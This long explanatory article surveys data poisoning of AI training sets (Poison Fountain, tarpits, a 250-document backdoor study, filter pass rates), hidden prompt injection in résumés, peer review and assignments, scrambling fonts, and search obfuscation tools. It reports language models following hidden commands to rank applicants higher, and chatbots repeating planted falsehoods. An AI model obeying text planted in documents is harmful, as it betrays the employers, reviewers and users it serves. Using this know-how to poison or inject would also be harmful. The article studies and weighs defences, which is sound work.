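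They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest read 260 billion. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which combined some ordinary text, an invented trigger and a stretch of random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after seeing the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Counting repeat runs and extra runs with different amounts of clean text, they trained 72 models.

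They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If it gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. In Anthropic's published charts, the perplexity of the two largest models stayed below about 30 without the trigger. In models trained on 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the team considered a rise of 50 enough to spoil the text noticeably. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough for the attack to work on any of the models.

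The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the backdoor worked in both. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to supply a fixed percentage of the training text, so attacking a large model would take millions of documents.

### Why this isn't general damage

People often leave out the trigger when they describe this result. An article on the technology site Stuff, for instance, says that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of AI models of any size. But Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and they assumed an attacker who wants the model to work normally for everyone who doesn't use the trigger. They also poisoned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, during further training, and it scored about the same on standard tests of ability as it did without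 the poison. If anything, the study shows that a few hundred poisoned documents can leave a model's general ability intact.

The number of poisoned documents needed probably stays constant because an invented trigger hardly ever appears in the rest of the training text, so clean text doesn't contradict the association that all 250 documents teach. A false statement about a popular programming language appears alongside a huge number of true ones that contradict it. Nightshade had this problem with pictures of dogs, and needed more poisoned pictures as the number of clean ones grew. Nobody has shown that false text follows the same rule, but the Nightshade result seems a better guide to Poison Fountain than the backdoor result.

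Poison Fountain's errors also don't all teach a model the same thing. Zhang and colleagues found that every defect they had confirmed by hand appeared exactly once in the 2,000 responses. A page with an invented baseball team doesn't reinforce a page with a faulty program. Large amounts of such material might teach a model that code is generally a bit less reliable than it is, but companies have trained good programming models on real code from the web, which is also full of mistakes.

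### Reaching the archive

AI companies don't publish what their crawlers keep, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for eight sources of poison or tarpit text that people had disclosed on Reddit. The table shows what the archive stored in the first half of 2026.

| Source | Captures | Different documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's own service | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
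| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other sources | 0 | 0 |

Of the five that left no trace, one blocked AI crawlers, another sent only messages about request limits, and a third was an ordinary blog. A fourth was a Poison Fountain site run by someone other than the developer, and the archive had no record of it. The archive had much more from Iocaine, with 4,353 different documents from two sites that its developer runs.

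Fourteen documents is a tiny number compared with the 7.7 billion or so that Common Crawl gathers in an average half-year, going by the *CuraWeb* figures. But the 14 came only from the project's own address. When another site passes the poison on, the archive stores the page under that site's name. Researchers can't find these pages by searching for a distinctive mistake either, because the service generates new mistakes each time. The true number could be much higher, and nobody has a good way to count it.

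### What the filters let through

Zhang and colleagues then ran the tools' text through FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, the public filters they also tried on raw web pages. The table shows how much each filter kept.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, imitating books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
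| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The raw pages in the last row make Poison Fountain look better than it is, because most of them weren't in English. Among raw pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. Poison Fountain did clearly worse than these ordinary English pages under FineWeb and slightly better under C4.

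None of the filters removed the text for being false. Nearly all the removals came from a single rule about the form of the words, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. FineWeb kept 27 of the text documents that the researchers had checked by hand, and 23 of those contained defects. Filtering didn't clean the mixture, but the sample is too small to show that it made the mixture worse.

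Much more of the code passed filtering. StarCoder2, a public filter for source code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 95.0% of files taken directly from the code-sharing site GitHub. About two thirds of the programs were faulty before filtering, and the share was about the same among those the filter kept. However, StarCoder2 was built for files in public code collections, so the 93.6% shows how many programs would pass if somebody uploaded them to such a collection. At least one other tool does upload poisoned code to GitHub, but Poison Fountain usually reaches web crawlers through websites, where the text filters apply.

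These filters are also bad at spotting poison that is known to work. The researchers tested them on material from three published attacks, pairing each poisoned example with a clean version. The filters kept poisoned and clean examples at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other.

Reddit users have argued about whether the output gets past the filters. Among 43 threads with testable claims, users said it did in 11 and expected the filters to remove it in 16. Both sides were partly right, since most tarpit text fails but the blogger's home-made version passed FineWeb's filters 69.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also searched part of the finished FineWeb collection and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. They couldn't look for Poison Fountain there because the collection ends in June 2025, before the project began.

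All of this concerns public filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their own, which outsiders can't test and which may be much stricter.

### Does any of it change a model?

No public evidence shows that Poison Fountain has made any model worse. *Anti-AI in the Wild* doesn't establish whether these tools degrade models, because nobody in the study trained a model on their output.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest experiment. The researchers trained small language models on web text in which 0.1% of the tokens came from added comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model preferred statements that praised the favoured company. Models trained without the poison did so a little over half the time. Finally, the researchers trained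 the models on clean data to follow instructions and behave safely, as companies do before releasing a chatbot. The table shows how far the poison shifted the preference, in percentage points.

| Model size | Before the later training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

False text without a trigger can influence a model, at least on a narrow question where all the false text supports the same answer. The later training removed most of that influence, and removed more of it from the larger models. Even the largest model was tiny by current standards, so we can only guess whether leading models would behave the same way. The result is still discouraging for Poison Fountain, whose errors don't all support the same answer.

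### Lies that chatbots look up

Reports of successful poisoning often describe something else. In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a false AI-written answer saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from J.D. Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, blamed this partly on clumsy summarising and partly on a Reddit community that invents news for AI models to pick up. The community had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

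An AI search tool can pick up such a story from a live page, so this doesn't show that the story had entered any model's training. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) gives an example with the same limitation, in which a journalist published a deliberately false article about hot-dog eating. ChatGPT repeated it but Claude didn't. When the journalist edited the article to say it wasn't satire, chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while, which suggests that they were reading the live page.

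Lies of this kind take effect quickly and don't have to be in a model's training data. They are also easier to undo, because the search company can stop using the page, which is much faster than retraining a model.

### What a developer can do

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and countermeasures, describes defences that can act before, during or after training. The easiest is to refuse text from known sources of poisoned data. Poison Fountain's developer announces new versions on a public forum, which AI companies can also read. Blocking the project's own address doesn't stop pages that arrive through participating sites, so a cautious company might also give more weight to publishers it already trusts. That would disadvantage small, honest websites that nobody has vetted.

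Removing duplicates helps against simple tarpits such as the blogger's maze, which served the same few pages under many addresses, but it does almost nothing against Poison Fountain, whose text never repeats.

A company could instead check whether the content is right. Software can look up whether a function exists and run a program to see what it does. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find defects that people had already identified, and the best model agreed with the human labels only moderately (0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.92 among the people). None of the six was a leading model by late 2026, so a large company could probably do better. Cost is the harder problem, since somebody would have to pay for a capable model to read billions of pages. Checking code costs less and is more reliable.

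Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish like that used in the 250-document study, but that about two thirds of false claims survived in the new wording.

Later training is another defence. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then kept training the model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and earlier studies disagree about this. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the study, told Nolan (2025), in *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*, that companies should treat data as manufacturers treat their supplies, by checking where it comes from, filtering it harder and testing the finished model for bad behaviour.

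Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who moves second. Anthropic makes language models and has an interest in saying so, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made much the same argument about face cloaks. The argument holds especially well for general damage. A company measures a new model's programming ability before release, and if the score drops, it can return to an earlier copy and look for the cause. A small fault in one subject is harder to catch. Mavroudis said of backdoors that a model that doesn't respond at all is easy to detect, but one that is "just handicapped" is not.

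### Is it civil disobedience?

In the Stuff article, three researchers at Monash University in Australia argue that poisoning can sometimes be a justified form of civil disobedience. People have long broken unjust rules, as Rosa Parks did on a bus in Alabama, and workers have long sabotaged their employers, as when hotel staff put salt in the sugar bowls. The researchers argue that poisoning AI companies' data may serve justice, even if it is illegal, when governments let those companies damage people's privacy, copyright, jobs or elections. They quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

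Rawls's account of civil disobedience doesn't fit Poison Fountain well, though. He had in mind people who break the law openly, accept the punishment and try to persuade their fellow citizens that a law or policy is unjust. Poison Fountain's members are anonymous, and their method works best when nobody recognises the poisoned text. They also describe it as a weapon, which doesn't suggest that they aim to persuade.

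A defender could answer that the project itself is public, even if the individual pages aren't labelled, and that secret law-breaking is sometimes admirable too, as when people hid escaped slaves. That example shows that secrecy alone doesn't make an act wrong. But those who hid slaves protected particular people, and it's hard to name anyone protected by a faulty program on a website. A site owner who only wants to stay out of a training set could label the false pages openly, but a label would defeat Poison Fountain's purpose.

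Wilkowski (2026) raises a similar doubt in *AI poisoning*, a Polish blog post. Wilkowski accepts that people can often manipulate models, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content. For example, an illustrator whose pictures are in a training set gains nothing when a chatbot gets a baseball team wrong.

### Who gets hurt

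Feeding false text to a language model is likely to harm the people who use it before it harms the company that owns it. The Stuff article concedes that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that systems for hospitals and banks are often trained on narrower collections of data with fewer checks, which may make them easier to poison than ChatGPT.

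Supporters can reply that chatbots already make mistakes, and that worse mistakes would teach people to stop trusting them. That might happen if the mistakes were obvious, like the rabies story. But Poison Fountain's errors are meant to look right, and a programmer who copies a subtly faulty function may not find out until it fails.

People who share Hinton's fear have a more serious reply, which is that some bad answers would be worth accepting to slow down advanced AI if it could kill everyone. But that argument depends on the poison slowing AI down, and evidence for that is missing. Poison Fountain may do very little to anyone, good or bad. If it does have an effect, the effect will probably be largest on developers who can't afford good defences, such as universities and small companies. Graf and colleagues point out that languages with little text online are easier to saturate, and that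 developers who publish their data and filters give an attacker more information to use. The leading companies, which the project's members fear most, are likely to be the least affected.

Propagandists can use the same means. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments planted on other people's web pages would end up in training text. They did this by simulation, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those got through the filters:

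0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

On those figures, getting 250 documents into a collection would mean trying about 190,000 pages. That is too many for one person, but a government or company that already runs fake accounts could manage it. Such an attacker would want the model to favour a product or repeat a political claim.

Activists can fairly say that propagandists would have thought of this without them, and that public attacks push companies to improve their filters. Researchers defended publishing the 250-document study on similar grounds. Poison Fountain's scattered errors are also useless as propaganda because they promote nothing. But in the Reddit community, thousands of people are learning to do exactly what a propagandist does, repeating one false story until an AI search tool presents it as true, even if this story is a joke about rabies.

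### Legal risk

The Stuff article says that the legal position of individuals who poison data is unclear, and that American or British computer-misuse laws might apply. Neither country's law mentions training data.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who knowingly transmits information or code and "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program, and almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. Intent is usually difficult to prove, but a prosecutor could quote Poison Fountain's statement that it wants to inflict damage. A site owner would answer that the company's crawler took the page uninvited, and that publishing nonsense on one's own website isn't an attack on someone else's computer. This defense looks stronger if the site's robots.txt file had disallowed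 the crawler. The prosecutor would also have to show that the page caused damage, which is very hard when nobody can measure any, although the law also covers attempts.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair a program or the reliability of data. Recklessness can be enough, and the impairment doesn't have to happen. It is unclear whether answering a crawler's request is an unauthorised act, since the company that runs the crawler asked for the page.

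People who plant false text outside their own websites take more risk. Site owners almost certainly forbid planting false comments on their pages or uploading faulty programs to their code-sharing sites. Feeding false material to a chatbot through a personal account probably breaks the company's terms of service, but those terms don't normally bind a site owner who never agreed to them.

Poison Fountain adds a risk that a home-made page doesn't have, because the site owner doesn't see the text the service supplies. In the sample Zhang and colleagues checked, 41.8% of the text documents stated a fabricated fact. If the server mistakes a human visitor for a crawler and the visitor reads a fabricated fact about a real person, the site owner could face a defamation complaint while the project's developer stays anonymous.

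## Hidden text that only machines read

Some people hide text in a document so that an AI system will read it but a human reader won't notice it. A job applicant might add a line in white type telling the screening software to rank her first. This is prompt injection, because the software takes an instruction from the document instead of from its user. A hidden line takes effect as soon as a model reads it and changes only that one answer, whereas Poison Fountain's text has to get into a model's training data first.

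### Why a model follows text in a document

When an employer screens applications with a language model, the screening software joins the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé into one text, which the model receives as a single sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give priority to the employer's instructions, but this is a learned tendency and sometimes fails.

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, states the condition for an attack formally. Write I for the part of the text that the model treats as instructions, and t for some piece of the résumé. The attack needs a t such that

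t ⊆ I.

If the software pastes the résumé after the employer's instructions without marking where it begins, the model could treat every line of the résumé as part of those instructions.

The applicant also needs software to read text that a person can't see. A PDF or web page stores characters along with their colour, size and position. A person sees the finished page, but much of the software that prepares documents for language models extracts only the characters. The model then receives white words on a white background as ordinary text.

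### How many applicants hide text

Before employers used language models, applicants hid keywords such as "Microsoft Excel" in their résumés because older software searched for them. Hidden commands to chatbots became much more common in 2025, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes* (2025). Recruiters were still finding them in 2026, and Expats.cz's *Job seekers in Czechia are hiding secret AI prompts in their CVs* (2026) reports cases in the Czech Republic. Srivastava's *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* (2026) describes a case in the United States, where the head of a captioning company found a concealed prompt in one application for a legal and compliance job.

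Estimates of how common hidden text is in résumés vary widely. In a survey by the hiring software company Greenhouse, 41% of American job seekers admitted using it to get past AI filters, according to Fortune (2025). But Greenhouse found white text in only 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025, Entrepreneur reports. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Its head of AI told The Independent that the share among all résumés was probably in the single digits.

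The survey counted people and the companies counted documents, so someone who tried the trick in one application out of a hundred counts fully in the survey but hardly at all in the scans. That probably explains only part of the gap. Some respondents may also have been thinking of ordinary keyword padding.

The most detailed count comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which searched 196,682 real résumés held by the recruiting company hireEZ. Its detector flagged 2,030, or about 1%. According to the abstract, the practice has become noticeably more common in the past one to two years, but the paper's figures are mixed. In the dataset that goes back furthest, the share was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other dataset, the share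 also fell, but the estimated number of such résumés kept growing because more people were applying.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained only hidden keywords, qualifications or other job-related text, with no command. The paper's percentages imply that about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a command. The true number of résumés with hidden text could be higher or lower than the number flagged. Manual checks suggested that about one flag in seven was a false alarm, such as a leftover from a template. The researchers also checked 100 résumés that their detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of the passed résumés could still contain some.

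### Does it get anyone an interview?

Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) describes an applicant who hid a command in his résumé and said he got an interview within 24 hours and two more that week. He may have gotten the interviews because he was a good candidate. Recruiters quoted in Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* doubt that the trick works, and many of them still prefer to read résumés themselves. Zhang and colleagues had no data on who was hired and chose not to test the trick on working systems, so the only controlled evidence comes from laboratories.

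Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. They added one line to a résumé, either praising the applicant or ordering the model to put the applicant first. They measured the gain as

gain = rank without the line − rank with the line,

so someone who moves from sixth to second gains four places. In one test all ten applicants were equally qualified. In another, five had ten years of experience and five had five years. The table shows the average gain when only one applicant had the line.

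| Applicant with the added line | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| One of the five stronger | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One of the five weaker | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Among equally strong applicants, each starts in the middle on average and can gain at most 4.5 places, so a single line produced most of the possible gain with DeepSeek. According to the paper, weaker applicants could occasionally overtake stronger ones. That seems to understate DeepSeek's response to a command. If the model normally ranks the five weaker applicants in the bottom half, they start in eighth place on average, and a gain of 6.5 places moves them to first or second.

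The gains shrank as more applicants added the line and were close to zero once about 80% had done so. This is partly because ten ranks always add up to 55, so the average gain has to be zero if everyone cheats. The trick becomes less useful as it spreads, even if employers do nothing. But when only one applicant cheats and gains 4.2 places, the other nine job seekers lose about half a place each.

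Newer models didn't always resist attacks better. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate 150 pairs of real job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles as poor, possible or strong matches. An attack succeeded if it raised the rating. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, and how often a hidden command still worked after the researchers added a sentence telling the model to reject anyone trying to cheat.

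| Model | Hidden keywords | Hidden command | Hidden command, with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 39% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Mini, much reasoning | 9% | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 94% | 92% | 23% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 83% | 8% |

The two GPT-5 Mini rows show the same model with different settings. An employer would have been fooled nine times in ten using the quick, cheap setting, and about one time in five if the model reasoned for longer. The warning helped every model against hidden commands, but it worked much less well against some other kinds of hidden text. Mu and colleagues report that it also increased wrongful rejections by 12.5%.

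Most real applicants who hide text use keywords, although keywords did much worse than commands in two rows of the table and about equally well in the other three. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because many hiring systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then compare these with the job requirements. A hidden list of skills can end up in the skills field, while a command belongs in no field and may be dropped before any model reads it. The laboratory tests gave the text straight to a model, so they may overstate how well commands work in practice and understate how well keywords do.

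### Hidden lines in academic papers

*Prompt injection in peer review* reports that in July 2025 journalists at Nikkei and elsewhere found dozens of preprints (papers posted before formal review) containing hidden text that asked AI reviewers for a positive review. The authors thought some reviewers might give the paper to a chatbot and submit its answer.

One author who hid a request for praise in a paper defended the secrecy in *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025). The interviewer asked why the author hadn't hidden a harmless request instead, such as one for a risotto recipe. The author had since come round to that idea, because it might not have risked rejection, but thought a reviewer who saw the recipe would notice the trap and get around it. The secrecy matters less than the fact that a request for praise lets the author benefit from a reviewer's carelessness,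 while a recipe only exposes it.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest, forbids authors from planting instructions that influence a review, and may reject all the papers of those who do. But it accepts hidden text meant to detect reviewers' use of AI, and in 2026 its organisers put such text in every submitted paper.

In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe a review process they organised, in which reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned AI altogether, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

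1. The organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked each match, in case the reviewer had simply noticed the trap and mentioned it.

The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases was below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. The organisers put the chance of even one false match across all the reviews under the ban at 0.0001.

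The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of these reviewers, 398 had submitted papers that listed them as the designated reviewer, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers without further review. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* had warned that reviewers who broke the AI policy might have their own submissions rejected, whatever their quality.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of the total, but the true share of rule-breakers under the ban must have been higher, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI and the trap missed anyone who reworded the chatbot's answer. News of the trap had also spread early in the review period. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless cases.

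Some scientists object to the practice. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a critic named Atito calls it a "poor mechanism" that blames reviewers for wider problems with peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replies that it is workable and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. Both may be right, since catching reviewers who broke a promise doesn't reduce the workload that led them to break it.

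### The same trap in the classroom

Some teachers hide a line in an assignment, such as a request to mention pineapples in an essay on the French Revolution. A student who copies the whole assignment into a chatbot copies the line too, and may hand in an essay that mentions pineapples. Pasted text usually loses its colour, which makes the line visible in the chatbot's window, so a student who notices it can delete it. Like ICML's method, this mostly catches people who don't check for hidden instructions.

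Hidden text can also catch the wrong people. A blind student whose software reads the assignment aloud hears the hidden line as part of the task and may follow it, for example by writing about pineapples. ICML chose its phrases at random and had a person check every match. A teacher who checks thirty essays for one odd word has much weaker evidence, which might justify a conversation with the student but hardly a penalty by itself.

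An applicant uses hidden text against a company that may never have a person read her application. Conferences and schools use it against people whose papers or grades they control. Employers have similar power over applicants, and hireEZ has already built Zhang and colleagues' detectors into its products. Anyone can hide text, but only institutions can punish people for what they find, so an applicant has to hope that nobody looks.

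### The hot-dog champion

Planted text can work even when it is visible and contains no command. In February 2026, a journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. According to the account quoted by Schneier, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking less than a day later.

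The speed is further evidence that the chatbots found the page through web search, since companies don't collect a page, train a model on it and release the model within a day. The journalist's page probably had no competition, because nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology reporters. A false page about a popular subject would compete with thousands of true ones.

Search can also spread a correction. On the day Schneier posted about the hoax, one of his readers asked Grok, another chatbot, who the reigning champion was. Grok named the journalist, but it explained that he had invented the contest, and it described the press coverage.

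Wilkowski gives a similar example from the same month, when Google's AI answers described an invented cat that wore a top hat, spoke Cantonese and liked sweets. Wilkowski adds that a planted command affects only a particular user and system, and that the company eventually updates its protections. The same seems true of the cat hoax. These hoaxes show that chatbots rely too readily on web pages, but they do the companies little harm beyond embarrassment.

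Some website owners want to use hidden commands against crawlers. In *Consent, LLM scrapers, and poisoning the well*, Bailey proposes ending each blog post with a hidden instruction that would make a model produce a huge and expensive answer. Bailey also wants to hide the instruction from screen readers so that blind visitors don't hear it. But a crawler collecting training text only stores the page, so no model follows the instruction at that point. The instruction could take effect when a chatbot opens the page to answer someone's question, and that person would then get the spoiled answer.

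### Fonts that scramble the text underneath

A font can do the reverse of white text by letting people read words that software can't. A computer stores each letter as a number, and the font determines which shape appears for that number. A tool can replace the number for "a" with a meaningless one and supply a font that draws "a" for the new number. The text then looks normal to a reader, but a crawler that copies the numbers gets nonsense.

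According to *Sans AI is a font readable by humans* (Bledsoe, 2026), RMIT University in Melbourne released a tool of this kind, Sans AI, in December 2026 with the advertising agency TBWA\Melbourne and the Australian Writers' Guild. The font looks like Courier, a typewriter font often used for screenplays (Foley, 2026, *This free anti-AI font was designed to fool the bots*).

In *Sans AI*, the developer Tom MacWright (2026) took the tool apart and found that it works differently on social media and the web. The social media option swaps some letters for Cyrillic lookalikes and stores words backwards, with an invisible mark that makes them display correctly, so it needs no special font. The web option uses the scrambled numbers and the special font. It also adds a hidden request for AI systems to avoid reading the text and to tell their users that the author has refused consent. This request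 is also a prompt injection.

The Inclusive Lens' *Sans AI reads fine to AI* (2026), a post by a blind blogger, reports a small test of the tool. The blogger opened a one-page sample PDF with VoiceOver, which reads the screen aloud on Apple computers. In two applications VoiceOver announced "content is empty", and in a third it found no text. The blogger then gave the file to Claude, which couldn't extract any text either, so it looked at the page as an image and read all nine paragraphs word for word within seconds.

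That was one page and one model, but the result is unsurprising because the font has to keep the page readable by eye. RMIT acknowledges that software can still read the words from an image, and says the tool is meant to stop mass collection of text. A crawler that only copies text would get nothing useful, and training filters would probably discard the scrambled page.

Blind readers bear most of the harm. The Inclusive Lens tried Apple's image recognition as a substitute and got a three-sentence summary that changed with every scan. The international accessibility guidelines for web pages define text as characters that software can determine, so a page in Sans AI contains no text by that definition. RMIT has committed to those guidelines. Its page for the tool warns that scrambling may affect copying, searching and automatic translation, but doesn't mention screen readers. Search engines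 also index the stored characters, so a scrambled article will probably be hard to find.

ShieldFont, released earlier in 2026 by a design studio and a type foundry, replaces about a quarter of the words in the stored text with plausible decoys and displays the real words on the screen. A crawler gets fluent nonsense, which may be more likely to pass a filter than random symbols. The makers tried to give screen readers the real text, but when The Inclusive Lens tested the tool's demonstration page, the screen reader read decoys aloud. The makers advise against using ShieldFont on sites that have to meet accessibility rules.

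Attackers can also use the technique against ordinary users. In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues studied altered fonts that show people a harmless page while a language model reads hidden instructions in the same place. Someone who asks an AI assistant to summarise such a page can't see the instructions the assistant has read.

### What simple defences do

Shortly before ICML's 2026 submission deadline, the organisers tested how often leading models followed their hidden instruction, and most did so more than 80% of the time. Mu and colleagues found far lower rates for hidden commands, from 8% to 39%, on every model except GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning. This may be partly because adding two odd phrases to a review doesn't conflict with the task of writing one, while rating a poor candidate highly conflicts with the task of judging candidates. If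 so, developers may find it easier to train models to resist dishonest commands than harmless-looking ones, and the conference's hidden instruction could keep working after applicants' hidden commands have stopped. The ICML figure is almost a year old, and models released since then may behave differently.

Employers can block hidden text without better models. Their software can discard any text that wouldn't be visible on the page, or have the model read the page as an image. Either method keeps the model from reading white text on a white page. Agarwal and colleagues noticed that success in their tests might depend on how a model read the PDF.

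Barach points out that this leaves applicants with a dilemma, because a human reviewer can see any command that survives. That argument is sound, but his experiment adds little to it. He reports that marking off the applicant's text as untrusted data stopped every attack on 104 synthetic documents. The screener was a simple program he had written to follow commands outside the marked area and ignore those inside it. Real models don't ignore marked commands so reliably.

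A large employer can also easily afford to check résumés for hidden text. One detector by Zhang and colleagues looks for tiny or camouflaged text and sends only the suspicious passages to a language model. It cost about $20 for 200,000 résumés. Their other detector compares an image of every page with the extracted text, and would have cost about $2,680 for the same number, or 1.3 cents each. Neither detector helps against the hot-dog page, which showed the same false text to everybody, so a search company has to judge whether the source is trustworthy.

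For a company that crawls billions of pages, 1.3 cents a page would be a real expense, so scrambling fonts have a better chance than hidden text. But the company wouldn't need to pay that for every page. Sans AI's web option uses numbers that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so a crawler can recognise scrambled pages at once and read only those as images. It can also skip them, as long as few people use the font.

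## Withholding or falsifying data as a group

People also supply AI systems with data by using them, through their searches, clicks, ratings and posts. They can withhold or falsify some of this data without altering a picture or running a server. But one person's share is usually too small for a company to notice, so most plans depend on many people acting together.

### False searches and false clicks

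The simplest tools work for one person at a time. In 2006 Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides its user's real searches among false ones, according to Adland's *AdNauseam* (2016). They call this tactic obfuscation, and Nissenbaum later wrote a book about it with Finn Brunton. Critics say such tools are dishonest, waste resources and pollute databases, so Brunton and Nissenbaum ask toolmakers whether their aim is a good one and whether something else could achieve it with fewer drawbacks.

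False searches hide real ones only if the search engine can't tell them apart. *TrackMeNot* (2011) explains that the first version of TrackMeNot took its false searches from a fixed list of words, so any search outside the list had to be the user's own. The makers fixed this within a month. In *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) still picked out some of the real searches by grouping searches by meaning. *Plausible Deniability in Web Search* (2017) describes another test, in which researchers broke the protection with ordinary classifiers and a much shorter history of the user's searches than a search engine usually has.

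AdNauseam, also by Howe and Nissenbaum, hides advertisements and clicks on them in the background. *Engineering Privacy and Protest* explains that the clicks are meant to spoil the profiles that advertising networks build and to make advertisers, who often pay by the click, distrust the networks. With the default settings, the user sees no advertisements from sites that track her, so the networks have no real clicks to find. The false clicks mainly serve to spoil the networks' data in bulk and to protest.

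Those two purposes conflict, because a protest has to be noticeable, but a network that detects the false clicks can discard everything from that user. Howe and Nissenbaum let users decide how to balance the two by setting the chance of a click anywhere from 0% to 100%.

They admitted they had no evidence yet that the clicks changed anybody's profile. *HARPO* (2021) criticised the tool for clicking at random, without regard to how the networks build profiles. *The ad blocker that fights back* (2025), a blog post, reports a more favourable test from 2021, in which MIT Technology Review worked with Nissenbaum and found that Google accepted many of the clicks as genuine and billed the advertisers for them. The test doesn't show that any profile became less accurate.

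AdNauseam reached most of its users through the Chrome store, which is run by Google, the company it opposed. People had downloaded about 50,000 copies of the tool in six months when Google removed it from the store in January 2017. Google said that an extension should have a single clear purpose. On the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, AdNauseam's makers guessed that Google really objected to their support for a new standard that lets users refuse tracking.

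### Strikes, false data and gifts to a competitor

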